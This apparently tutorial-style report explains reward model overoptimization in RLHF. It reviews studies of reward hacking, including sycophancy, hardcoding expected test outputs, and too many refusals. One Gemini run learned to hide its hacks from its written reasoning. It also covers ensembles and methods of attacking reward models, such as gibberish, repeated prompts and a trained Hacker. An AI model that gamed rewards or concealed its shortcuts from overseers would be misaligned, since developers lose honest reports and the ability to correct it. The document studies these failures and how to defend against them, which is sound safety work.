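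Suppose p is 0.01. With 3,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is log 61, or about 4.1, and the data limit is 2.9σ. With 300,000, it is log 6,001, or about 8.7, and the limit is 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half. Raising it by another σ would take about 32 million comparisons in total.

The policy may not get near this limit. Aouad and colleagues proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of √2 of it, but only as the amount of data and the allowed divergence grow without bound. For p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, their formula for the achievable gain gives about 2.0σ, less than half the limit.

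They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labeled up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score along each curve.

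For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, proportional to √(log M) plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores. A curve in √M explained 80%, and a straight line in M 57%. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from the predicted one. For the two larger reward models, the predicted curve fit significantly better. The general pattern also held when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels. Under both the √(log M) and log M formulas, each additional comparison raises the peak score by less than the one before.

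The theory explains this fit only indirectly. The test prompts were new, so essentially none of the responses the reward models judged had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the mathematical model predicts no gain for such responses. The reward models succeeded because they had learned features that good responses share, which the mathematical model represents only loosely through p. The team also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. So the formula is better supported as a description of how returns diminish than as an exact limit for a particular training run.

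### Setting a divergence budget

The formula suggests allowing a KL divergence of about log(pM). With a smaller divergence, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons, while a larger one gives it more room to exploit errors without raising the limit. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that the true reward eventually falls beyond this point, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

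The recommended change in the budget doesn't depend on p, which nobody knows for a real task. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget, so a developer can measure the peak once and adjust the budget as more data arrive.

Suppose the email company has finished its first round of 2,500 comparisons. It draws several hundred drafts for each of a few dozen new emails and asks people to judge the drafts that the reward model picks from the first 10, 50 and 250. If quality peaks at around 50, the budget is log 50 − 49/50, or 2.9 nats of KL divergence. With all 5,000 comparisons, the budget would rise to 3.6 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 100 drafts. For best-of-n sampling, the rule amounts to doubling n whenever the data double. The company would still have to measure a separate budget for reinforcement learning, which uses more divergence for the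 same gain.

The derivation relies on independence assumptions that often fail:

- **Choosing the pairs.** The formula assumes that nobody used information about the rewards to choose which responses to compare. This is roughly true of a first round. In later rounds the drafts come from an improved policy, so the comparisons may support more optimization than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.
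- **Rewards of different responses.** In the model, learning that one draft is bad reveals nothing about the others. In reality, learning that the owner hates firm dates helps the reward model judge thousands of drafts. Errors spread the same way. If the reward model wrongly likes apologies, it overrates every draft that contains them, and the policy can find such drafts easily.
- **Relevance to the prompt.** The relevant responses are supposed to be a random selection, unrelated to their rewards or to the comparisons. If the owner labeled routine mail and the assistant now faces legal threats, few of the comparisons apply and the budget is too generous.

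### A small average error and a bad optimum

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that when the score rises by one point, the expected true reward rises by

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, optimization delivers 20% less true reward than the score indicates, but the true reward never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so the reward model's actual errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

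Errors do more damage when they are concentrated in a few responses. Suppose one in 10,000 of the assistant's drafts offers a refund that the company never approved, and the reward model overrates those drafts by 20 points. If the model is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.002 points, which looks excellent. But the policy with the highest score offers the refund in every email.

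In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a given distribution of training data, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error threshold, however low, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can meet the threshold and still make a very bad policy look best. A high score on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimize, unless the score is so high that the remaining errors wouldn't matter even if they all fell where they would do the most harm.

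A KL budget gives limited protection. A policy that writes the refund email every time would need a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which exceeds the company's budget of 3.6 nats. But a policy within that budget can still write the email almost half the time. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with the kinds of penalty that trainers use to keep a policy close to its starting point.

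### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates a draft by more than x points is 1/x². Only one draft in 100 million is then overrated by 10,000 points or more. A policy that writes such a draft once in every 1,000 emails raises its average score by at least 10 points. The divergence is roughly

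0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) ≈ 0.01 nats

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.001 points. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same change would require about 50,000 nats.

When errors are heavy-tailed, exploiting larger ones takes even less divergence for the same gain in score. An error of a million points, exploited once in 100,000 emails, also adds 10 points to the average score, and the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. Almost all of the assistant's emails are the same as before. The developer sees a much higher score and hardly any divergence, but the owner gets no better emails.

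Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimizing with a weak enough KL penalty does improve the true reward. The errors looked light-tailed in the open-source reward models they examined, so the failure is mainly a risk with other sources of reward that developers may use. Capping the score would prevent it, because an email sent once in 1,000 times could then add at most a thousandth of the capped range to the average score. But the cap would also hide real differences among the best emails.

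Even without heavy tails, a KL penalty may add little. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, and that it affected that score in the same way as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer could instead save copies of the policy during training, have people or a stronger reward model compare them, and keep the best one.

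### Reward hacking in recent training runs

Developers have continued to run into these problems, as DeepSeek did with its step-level graders and OpenAI did with its 2025 GPT-4o update. Automatic checks are also imperfect measures of the true reward.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They varied the quality of the reward and used a much larger model to judge the results. The weakest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favored refusals. When the smallest model was trained with it, the reward rose throughout training while the quality of the answers fell. The judge classified 43% of that model's answers as reward hacking.

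Larger models exploited the bad reward less often, but the 32-billion-parameter model still did so in 18% of its answers, and 55% of its answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. When the reward also included a check for keywords from a reference answer, these figures fell to 12% and 26%, and average quality improved.

Adding more checks did not always reduce hacking. When the team next rewarded answers for mentioning visual evidence, again checking by keyword, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 26% to 28%. The model could earn this reward by naming objects without using the image properly. On a separate task about charts, a judge that assessed whether the evidence matched the image reduced hacking.

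Yao and colleagues also checked whether training had caused the failures or left old ones in place. They looked only at answers that earned more reward than the model's answers had before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers, so training had selectively reinforced it. Developers can apply the same test by reading the outputs whose reward has risen most, which should reveal new loopholes sooner than reading a random sample.

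*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

The model mostly learned to write about its hacks less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

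This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning can help a developer tell whether an unexpected response exploits a loophole or is a good idea. If the email assistant writes that angry customers usually want to talk to someone, its one-sentence reply with a phone number may be a good idea. If it writes that short replies score well, the developer has probably found an error in the reward model. Penalizing the second explanation would teach the assistant to leave such explanations out.

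## Using the reward model's uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives the one-sentence reply with a phone number a single score, which could be based on hundreds of similar comparisons or be a guess from two. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to also estimate how reliable each score is. They proposed that software could use these estimates to ask people about the cases with the least certain scores, so fewer labels would be needed. The agent could also act cautiously in those cases, by asking the user or choosing a safer option.

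*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* did not list uncertainty estimates as a remedy for reward hacking, although later researchers have mostly used caution for that purpose. It also warned that the methods of 2018 could not reliably handle inputs unlike the training data. Optimization pushes a policy toward such inputs.

### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Suppose the reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer reply A to reply B. People may be evenly split, for example because only half the staff like first names in emails. Or the model may lack relevant training data, for example because both replies respond to a death and none of the labeled emails did. More labels would settle the second case but would only confirm the 50% in the first.

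Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement that more data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Only epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to buy more labels or distrust a high score. A single reward model can't separate the two, because it gives A and B equal scores in both cases. It may also be wrongly confident about unfamiliar emails and predict a 95% chance that one is preferred.

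### How an ensemble works

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the disagreement among its members serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built theirs as follows:

1. Copy a pretrained language model five times, and give each copy a new last layer with different random weights.
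2. Train every copy on the same comparisons, in a different order.
3. Score each new response with all five.

When the comparisons clearly show which response is better, the ensemble's members learn to give similar scores. Otherwise, their scores still depend partly on the random initial weights and the order of the data. If all five members predict a 50% chance that one response is preferred over another, annotators probably disagree about which is better. Predictions ranging from 10% to 90% probably mean that there are too few relevant comparisons.

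Training a policy requires a single reward, so the developer has to combine the scores. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. Here is an example with three members and λ = 0.5:

| | One sentence and a phone number | Short apology and a new date |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 4.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 |
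| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| Variance | 4.67 | 0.007 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.33 | 1.50 |

The phone number scores higher under the mean, and the apology scores higher under the other two rules. Under the variance rule, the choice changes when λ passes about 0.11.

The ensemble members' scores must also share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't provide. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

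Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can put more weight on the members with low scores, but pays β for each nat of divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

r̃ = −β · log[average of exp(−rᵢ/β)]

where rᵢ is the score from member i. With a very large β the adversary can't afford to change anything, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. At β = 1, the phone-number reply gets 0.07 and the apology 1.50.

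If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). With only a few members, the variance rule can penalize a reply too heavily. At λ = 1, it gives the phone-number reply a score of −2.67, although no member scored it below −1.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the weight of the KL penalty, which would save the developer from tuning λ. This default looks doubtful because a KL weight of 0.01 gives λ = 50, while Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning with the same KL weight. Hahami and colleagues also say that β need not equal the KL weight.

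### Choosing which pairs to label

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose which clips to label, and it helped in most of their tasks. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random instead. They wrote, without giving figures, that the ensemble had not improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the idea on summaries of Reddit posts. They started with about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had already compared. Their software repeatedly drew 16 pairs at a time and revealed the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tested three ways of choosing that pair: the prediction closest to 50%, the highest reward according to a randomly chosen ensemble member, and the greatest disagreement among members. None did significantly better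 than random choice.

Choosing pairs with predictions near 50% probably failed because people were divided on many of them. To find out why choosing pairs by the members' disagreement also failed, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The correlation between the members' disagreement and their actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

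Asghari and colleagues nevertheless succeeded in 2026 with what looks like the same idea. From sixteen responses, their information-directed procedure chose the pair on which 100 small predictors disagreed most. It did better than their online procedure, which chose two of the same sixteen at random. They don't discuss the earlier failures, so any explanation for the different results has to come from comparing the designs.

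Both teams used the same measure of disagreement, the variance of the predicted probability, which is low for pairs with a clear winner. If one ensemble member puts the difference between two scores at 3 points and another at 6, they give the higher-scoring response a 95% and a 99.8% chance of winning, so by this measure they hardly disagree. The measure fits Zhao and Jun's advice to label pairs whose winner is in doubt, even if other pairs have wider confidence intervals.

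However, the candidate pairs were very different. Gleave and Irving chose among existing pairs, and warned that this might understate the benefit. Sixteen new responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, many of them nearly identical, so choosing at random wastes labels. The responses also came from the current policy, so the labels could correct errors that the policy was about to exploit. Gleave and Irving would not have detected that benefit, because they measured accuracy on fixed test sets.

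Asghari and colleagues also did more to keep their predictors different. All 100 share an underlying network, so predictors with a shared base can still succeed. But each one adds the output of its own small random network, which training never changes. The trained part can learn to compensate for the random part where there are labels. Elsewhere it hasn't learned to do so, and the predictors continue to disagree.

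The larger number of members probably helped too. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. The same formula gives 14% for 100 members.

Simulated raters may have made the task easier, but Gleave and Irving also used simulated labels and still found disagreement a weak guide. The success probably came mainly from the better candidates. Asghari and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so a developer who copies only the disagreement measure may gain no more from it than Ibarz and colleagues did.

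### Training a policy to be cautious

Coste and colleagues tested cautious optimization in Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also ran versions in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, because human labelers often disagree.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of five 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy, since one member that greatly overrates a response can still raise the average.

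In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The variance penalty kept the policy to responses on which the ensemble members agreed. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

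However, randomly wrong labels are a fairly easy test for an ensemble, because they don't consistently favor one kind of response the way human mistakes often do. If labelers favor copied sentences, for example, every model in the ensemble learns to reward copying.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles in which each member came from a different one.

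On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate, at about 71%. Yet two reward models with different bases picked a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. When the team used the largest reward models to choose among sampled summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's at these rates:

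| Chosen by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| The mean of five with the same base | 87.3% |
| The mean of five with different bases | 90% |

Building each reward model on a separate base model gave a better ensemble, but it did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In an assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparison data were lists. After training, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so no way of combining their scores would have prevented them.

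Ensemble members built on the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation of a text. If that representation barely distinguishes a thorough answer from a long one, all the members are likely to confuse the two. Pretraining each member separately varies the representation, but the members still learn from the same comparisons. If no labeled email contains more than one apology, all five members may give a high score to an email with four. The variance of their scores is then close to zero, and the minimum is almost as high as the mean.

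Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They recommend estimates that explicitly represent how far a response is from the labeled data.

### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

Ensembles also need extra memory and computing, even when their members differ only in small add-on layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes this overhead and looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single trained reward model.

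One alternative that Hahami and colleagues favor is a Bayesian last layer. It replaces the fixed weights in the reward model's last layer with a normal distribution over possible weights and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. A single pass through the network then gives each response a mean score and a variance. The variance grows as the response's features move away from those the comparisons covered.

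Suppose the only feature is the number of apologies, and its weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The score's standard deviation would then be 0.2 for one apology and 0.8 for four. But thousands of comparisons would make the weight very certain, so the score's variance would be small even for four apologies. The method accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line, but not for the possibility that the relationship isn't linear.

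In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They trained the network only on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then used it on harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table shows how often the selected answer was correct.

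| How the answer was selected | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best number of samples | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 samples | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 samples | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 samples | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the two harder sets, the reward model with the penalty did worse than the reward model alone would have done with fewer samples. Choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on those sets, so using the reward model evidently made the selection worse.

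Part of the benefit may also come from penalizing answers that simply look unusual. In an example that Yu and colleagues analyze, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, which typical answers follow. A penalty for unfamiliarity works well when good answers look alike, as they do in grade-school math, but good emails vary much more.

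### Checking the estimates on the policy's own outputs

To test calibration, Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Their reward models were reasonably well calibrated, but disagreement among the ensemble members predicted error poorly. A developer who wants to use disagreement therefore has to test it separately.

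Gleave and Irving used fixed datasets. During training, a developer can run both tests on the same human comparisons of the current policy's responses that measure the reward model's accuracy:

1. Record every member's prediction for each pair, and have several people judge some of the pairs.
2. Sort the pairs by the average prediction, and compare it with how often people chose each response.
3. Sort the pairs again by disagreement, and count the errors in each group.

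If errors are no more common where the members disagree, there is little reason to penalize disagreement. Having several judgments per pair helps distinguish the members' errors from divided opinion. With 200 comparisons in ten groups, each group's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about nine for 400 comparisons in four groups.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked agreement between reward models without new labels. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A fall in agreement is a useful warning, but steady agreement is not reassuring, because the models also agreed about the lists.

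Calibration depends partly on how the developer stores the labels. Hahami and colleagues point out that a 51% preference and a 99% preference usually become the same label. If six of ten people prefer a reply, the developer can preserve that information by recording 60% instead of only the winner.

### What caution costs

Five reward models need roughly five times the compute of one, and pretraining a separate base for each would take far more. Coste and colleagues note that the most cautious rule, taking the minimum of the models' scores, sometimes reduces performance, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally worse than the mean or the median.

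Cautious scoring also penalizes good replies that are unusual. The phone-number reply in the example has a low cautious score because the members disagree about it, and they may disagree only because few labeled replies were that short. A policy trained on that score will avoid such replies, so people will rarely compare them and the disagreement will persist.

This puts the two uses proposed in 2018 in conflict. Choosing informative labels requires responses on which the members disagree, but a cautious policy learns not to write them. Between rounds of training, the email company could sample widely and ask the owner about the drafts on which the ensemble disagrees, including the phone-number reply. It could then apply the penalty only when it trains the version that answers customers. If the owner likes the phone-number reply, the new labels should bring the members' scores for it closer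 together, and the penalty would mostly disappear.

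## Searching for the reward model's errors with adversarial training

Sampling widely between rounds finds only errors that are fairly common in the assistant's drafts. The email company would probably miss an unapproved refund that appears in one draft in 10,000. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model. They compared these agents to red teams, groups that attack an organization's defenses to test them. The user would review what the agents found and add it to the feedback data.

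This is a form of adversarial training, which is best known from image recognition. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels can make a network misidentify its subject, and in 2018 the most effective defense was to train the network on altered photographs with the right labels. The labels don't need to be redone, because a cat with a few changed pixels is still a cat. But changing one word can turn a good email into a terrible one, so someone has to judge each example the search finds. Leike and colleagues worried that this extra demand for feedback might become too great to meet.

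### People as attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran an early trial at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts with one more sentence, and a classifier was supposed to reject every continuation that introduced an injury. The classifier was not a reward model, but it was also a learned judge with rare errors. The team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the finds:

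1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to be injuries.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors edited snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

After adversarial training, contractors using the tool took 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

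Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 snippets. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The low miss rate was largely due to a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Raters saw no loss of quality, because the story model could generate another continuation after each rejection.

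Doubling the time contractors needed to find an error is a modest gain for a classifier meant never to fail. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father was already dead, but researchers using the same tool could write blatant injuries that the classifier missed. Part of the gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognize the tool's odd word choices, which would slow the contractors down without making it better at judging injuries.

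The team also tried to train a language model as the attacker, without success. Training an attacker requires a way to tell when the classifier is wrong. But if a model could judge snippets more accurately than the best available classifier, the team could have used it to build a better classifier. They instead rewarded the attacker for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. These snippets were often harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and they lacked variety.

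### Training a policy to find errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, got a similar idea to work. They used two reward models, each scaled so that its scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is the score from the model under attack and r₂ the score from the other one, the loop runs as follows:

1. Train a searcher, a policy whose reward is r₁ − λ·r₂ if r₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise, its reward is r₁ minus a constant large enough to make this the worse outcome. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.
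2. Keep the responses that pass this threshold and whose r₁ − λ·r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each find with an ordinary response that the attacked model scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model, and stop when the searcher no longer succeeds. In their experiments, this took two rounds.

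No person reviews the finds, so the loop needs another way to separate errors from good but unusual answers. Suppose λ is 10 and the attacked model gives three drafts a score of 1.2. The other model gives 1.0 to an ordinary apology, −0.5 to the one-sentence reply with a phone number, and −2.0 to a draft with gibberish in the middle. The searcher's rewards, r₁ − 10·r₂, are then −8.8, 6.2 and 21.2. If the two models mostly agree about ordinary drafts, this reward has a standard deviation of about 9, and a draft has to reach roughly 18 to count as an error. Only the draft with gibberish reaches that threshold. The phone-number reply falls short of it at −0.5, but if the other model scored it −2.0, the loop would label it as bad.

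Large disagreements were much more informative than small ones. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between r₁ − λ·r₂ and true quality was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for the searcher's. This helps explain why disagreement among ensemble members had been a weak guide to error on ordinary text. The results also depended on the weight λ. Under a strict definition, 93% of the responses the searcher found in training were real errors, but that fell to 16% when both reward models had equal weight. Equal weights let the searcher succeed with responses that both models score highly, as long as one scores them higher than the other.

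Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that performed well on RewardBench. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the response found by the attack higher than the other response, but a judge preferred the other response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model attacked | A weakness the searcher found | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
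|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Online feedback can be seen as a mild form of adversarial training, because the policy finds some loopholes as it trains. But this is not an effective way to search for them. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was useful, people confirmed only 18 to 24% of its attacks on the reward models. The other responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

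The 24% in the table is also a reason to doubt that an AI judge can replace human review. On the same reward model, Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks than people did, perhaps because it misjudged them too.

### Policies trained on the repaired reward model

A repaired reward model is useful only if new policies have more trouble exploiting it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter policies. With their repaired reward model, a policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the test with a gold reward model, the policy's best quality was only slightly higher than with the ordinary one. The main benefit was that quality held up for longer, which matters most to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

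Training the reward model on about 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policy, and using more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared this method with one of their own. They kept the reward model frozen and trained two opponents. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores without arousing suspicion. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. Both keep learning from each other, and the Auditor then helps train the final policy, which receives

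r · A^γ

where r is the reward model's score and γ sets the severity. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, a score of 4 would shrink to 3.2 at the first of these values and to 0.2 at the other. The scores have to be positive, since shrinking a negative score would raise it.

The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means cheating on a program's tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The helpfulness results come from the sycophancy experiment, and length is in tokens (pieces of words).

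| Training | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
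| Frozen reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

This outside test partly confirms the 2025 method. The method undid about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in code gaming, but did only slightly better than averaging an ensemble. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to both reward models learning the same biases from the same data, which also limits ensembles. Bukharin and colleagues had also named this limitation.

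Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses only once, while the Auditor learned throughout the contest. Retraining the reward model in several rounds might have narrowed the Auditor's lead.

Their figures for the Auditor's accuracy are also inconsistent. They report that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit 79 to 84% of the time, depending on the task. They also report error rates of 4 to 9% for high-scoring responses, but error rates that low would put the ranking figure at 85% or more. The low error rates must therefore come from an easier set of responses.

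When a Hacker learned only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36% to 59%. Because of this risk, developers should use a Hacker to produce test cases and never as a starting point for the assistant.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Robustness carries over best between similar attacks. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length reduced it to 162. But the sycophancy Auditor lowered code gaming only from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 20%.

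Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this more systematically with small edits. Their software altered a rejected response for up to 512 steps, trying to make a 3-billion-parameter reward model score it above the preferred one. Training against a combination of attacks reduced the success rate from 93% to 63% for misspellings and word shuffling, and from 95% to 65% for word swaps chosen with access to the model's weights.

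The combined training did not include attacks that replace words with plausible alternatives suggested by a language model. After the training, these attacks still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, but they needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. The training slowed this unfamiliar attack but did not stop it, much as the injury classifier's training had slowed the contractors.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show how much a search can miss if it considers only readable text. They attacked a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test. Two versions of a trained searcher produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases. Random gibberish scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the errors are specific to certain gibberish, and finding them takes optimization.

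This kind of gibberish probably poses little threat to a policy that starts from fluent text and trains with a KL penalty. But it exposes a weakness in the stopping rule, because when a searcher stops succeeding, the developer learns only that this particular searcher can't find more errors. It would be better to stop when a different kind of searcher, whose finds have never been used in training, also fails. The search also has to be repeated for each new reward model, since Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one large reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

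Adversarial training had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Bukharin and colleagues' reward model went from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench, and Tamber and colleagues' combined training lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter version of their reward model to train policies. These drifted less from the starting model than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and an AI judge preferred them by 46% to 43%, or 46% to 40% with a stronger KL penalty.

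### Who labels the finds

Labeling increased in the injury project, as Leike and colleagues had feared. People labeled all 18,910 adversarial training examples, a number equal to 11% of the original training set. They also labeled each of the 100,033 test snippets at least twice, for more than 200,000 judgments. Finding the examples was expensive too. Finding 1,000 new failures at 26 minutes each would take 433 hours and cost about $8,700 at $20 an hour.

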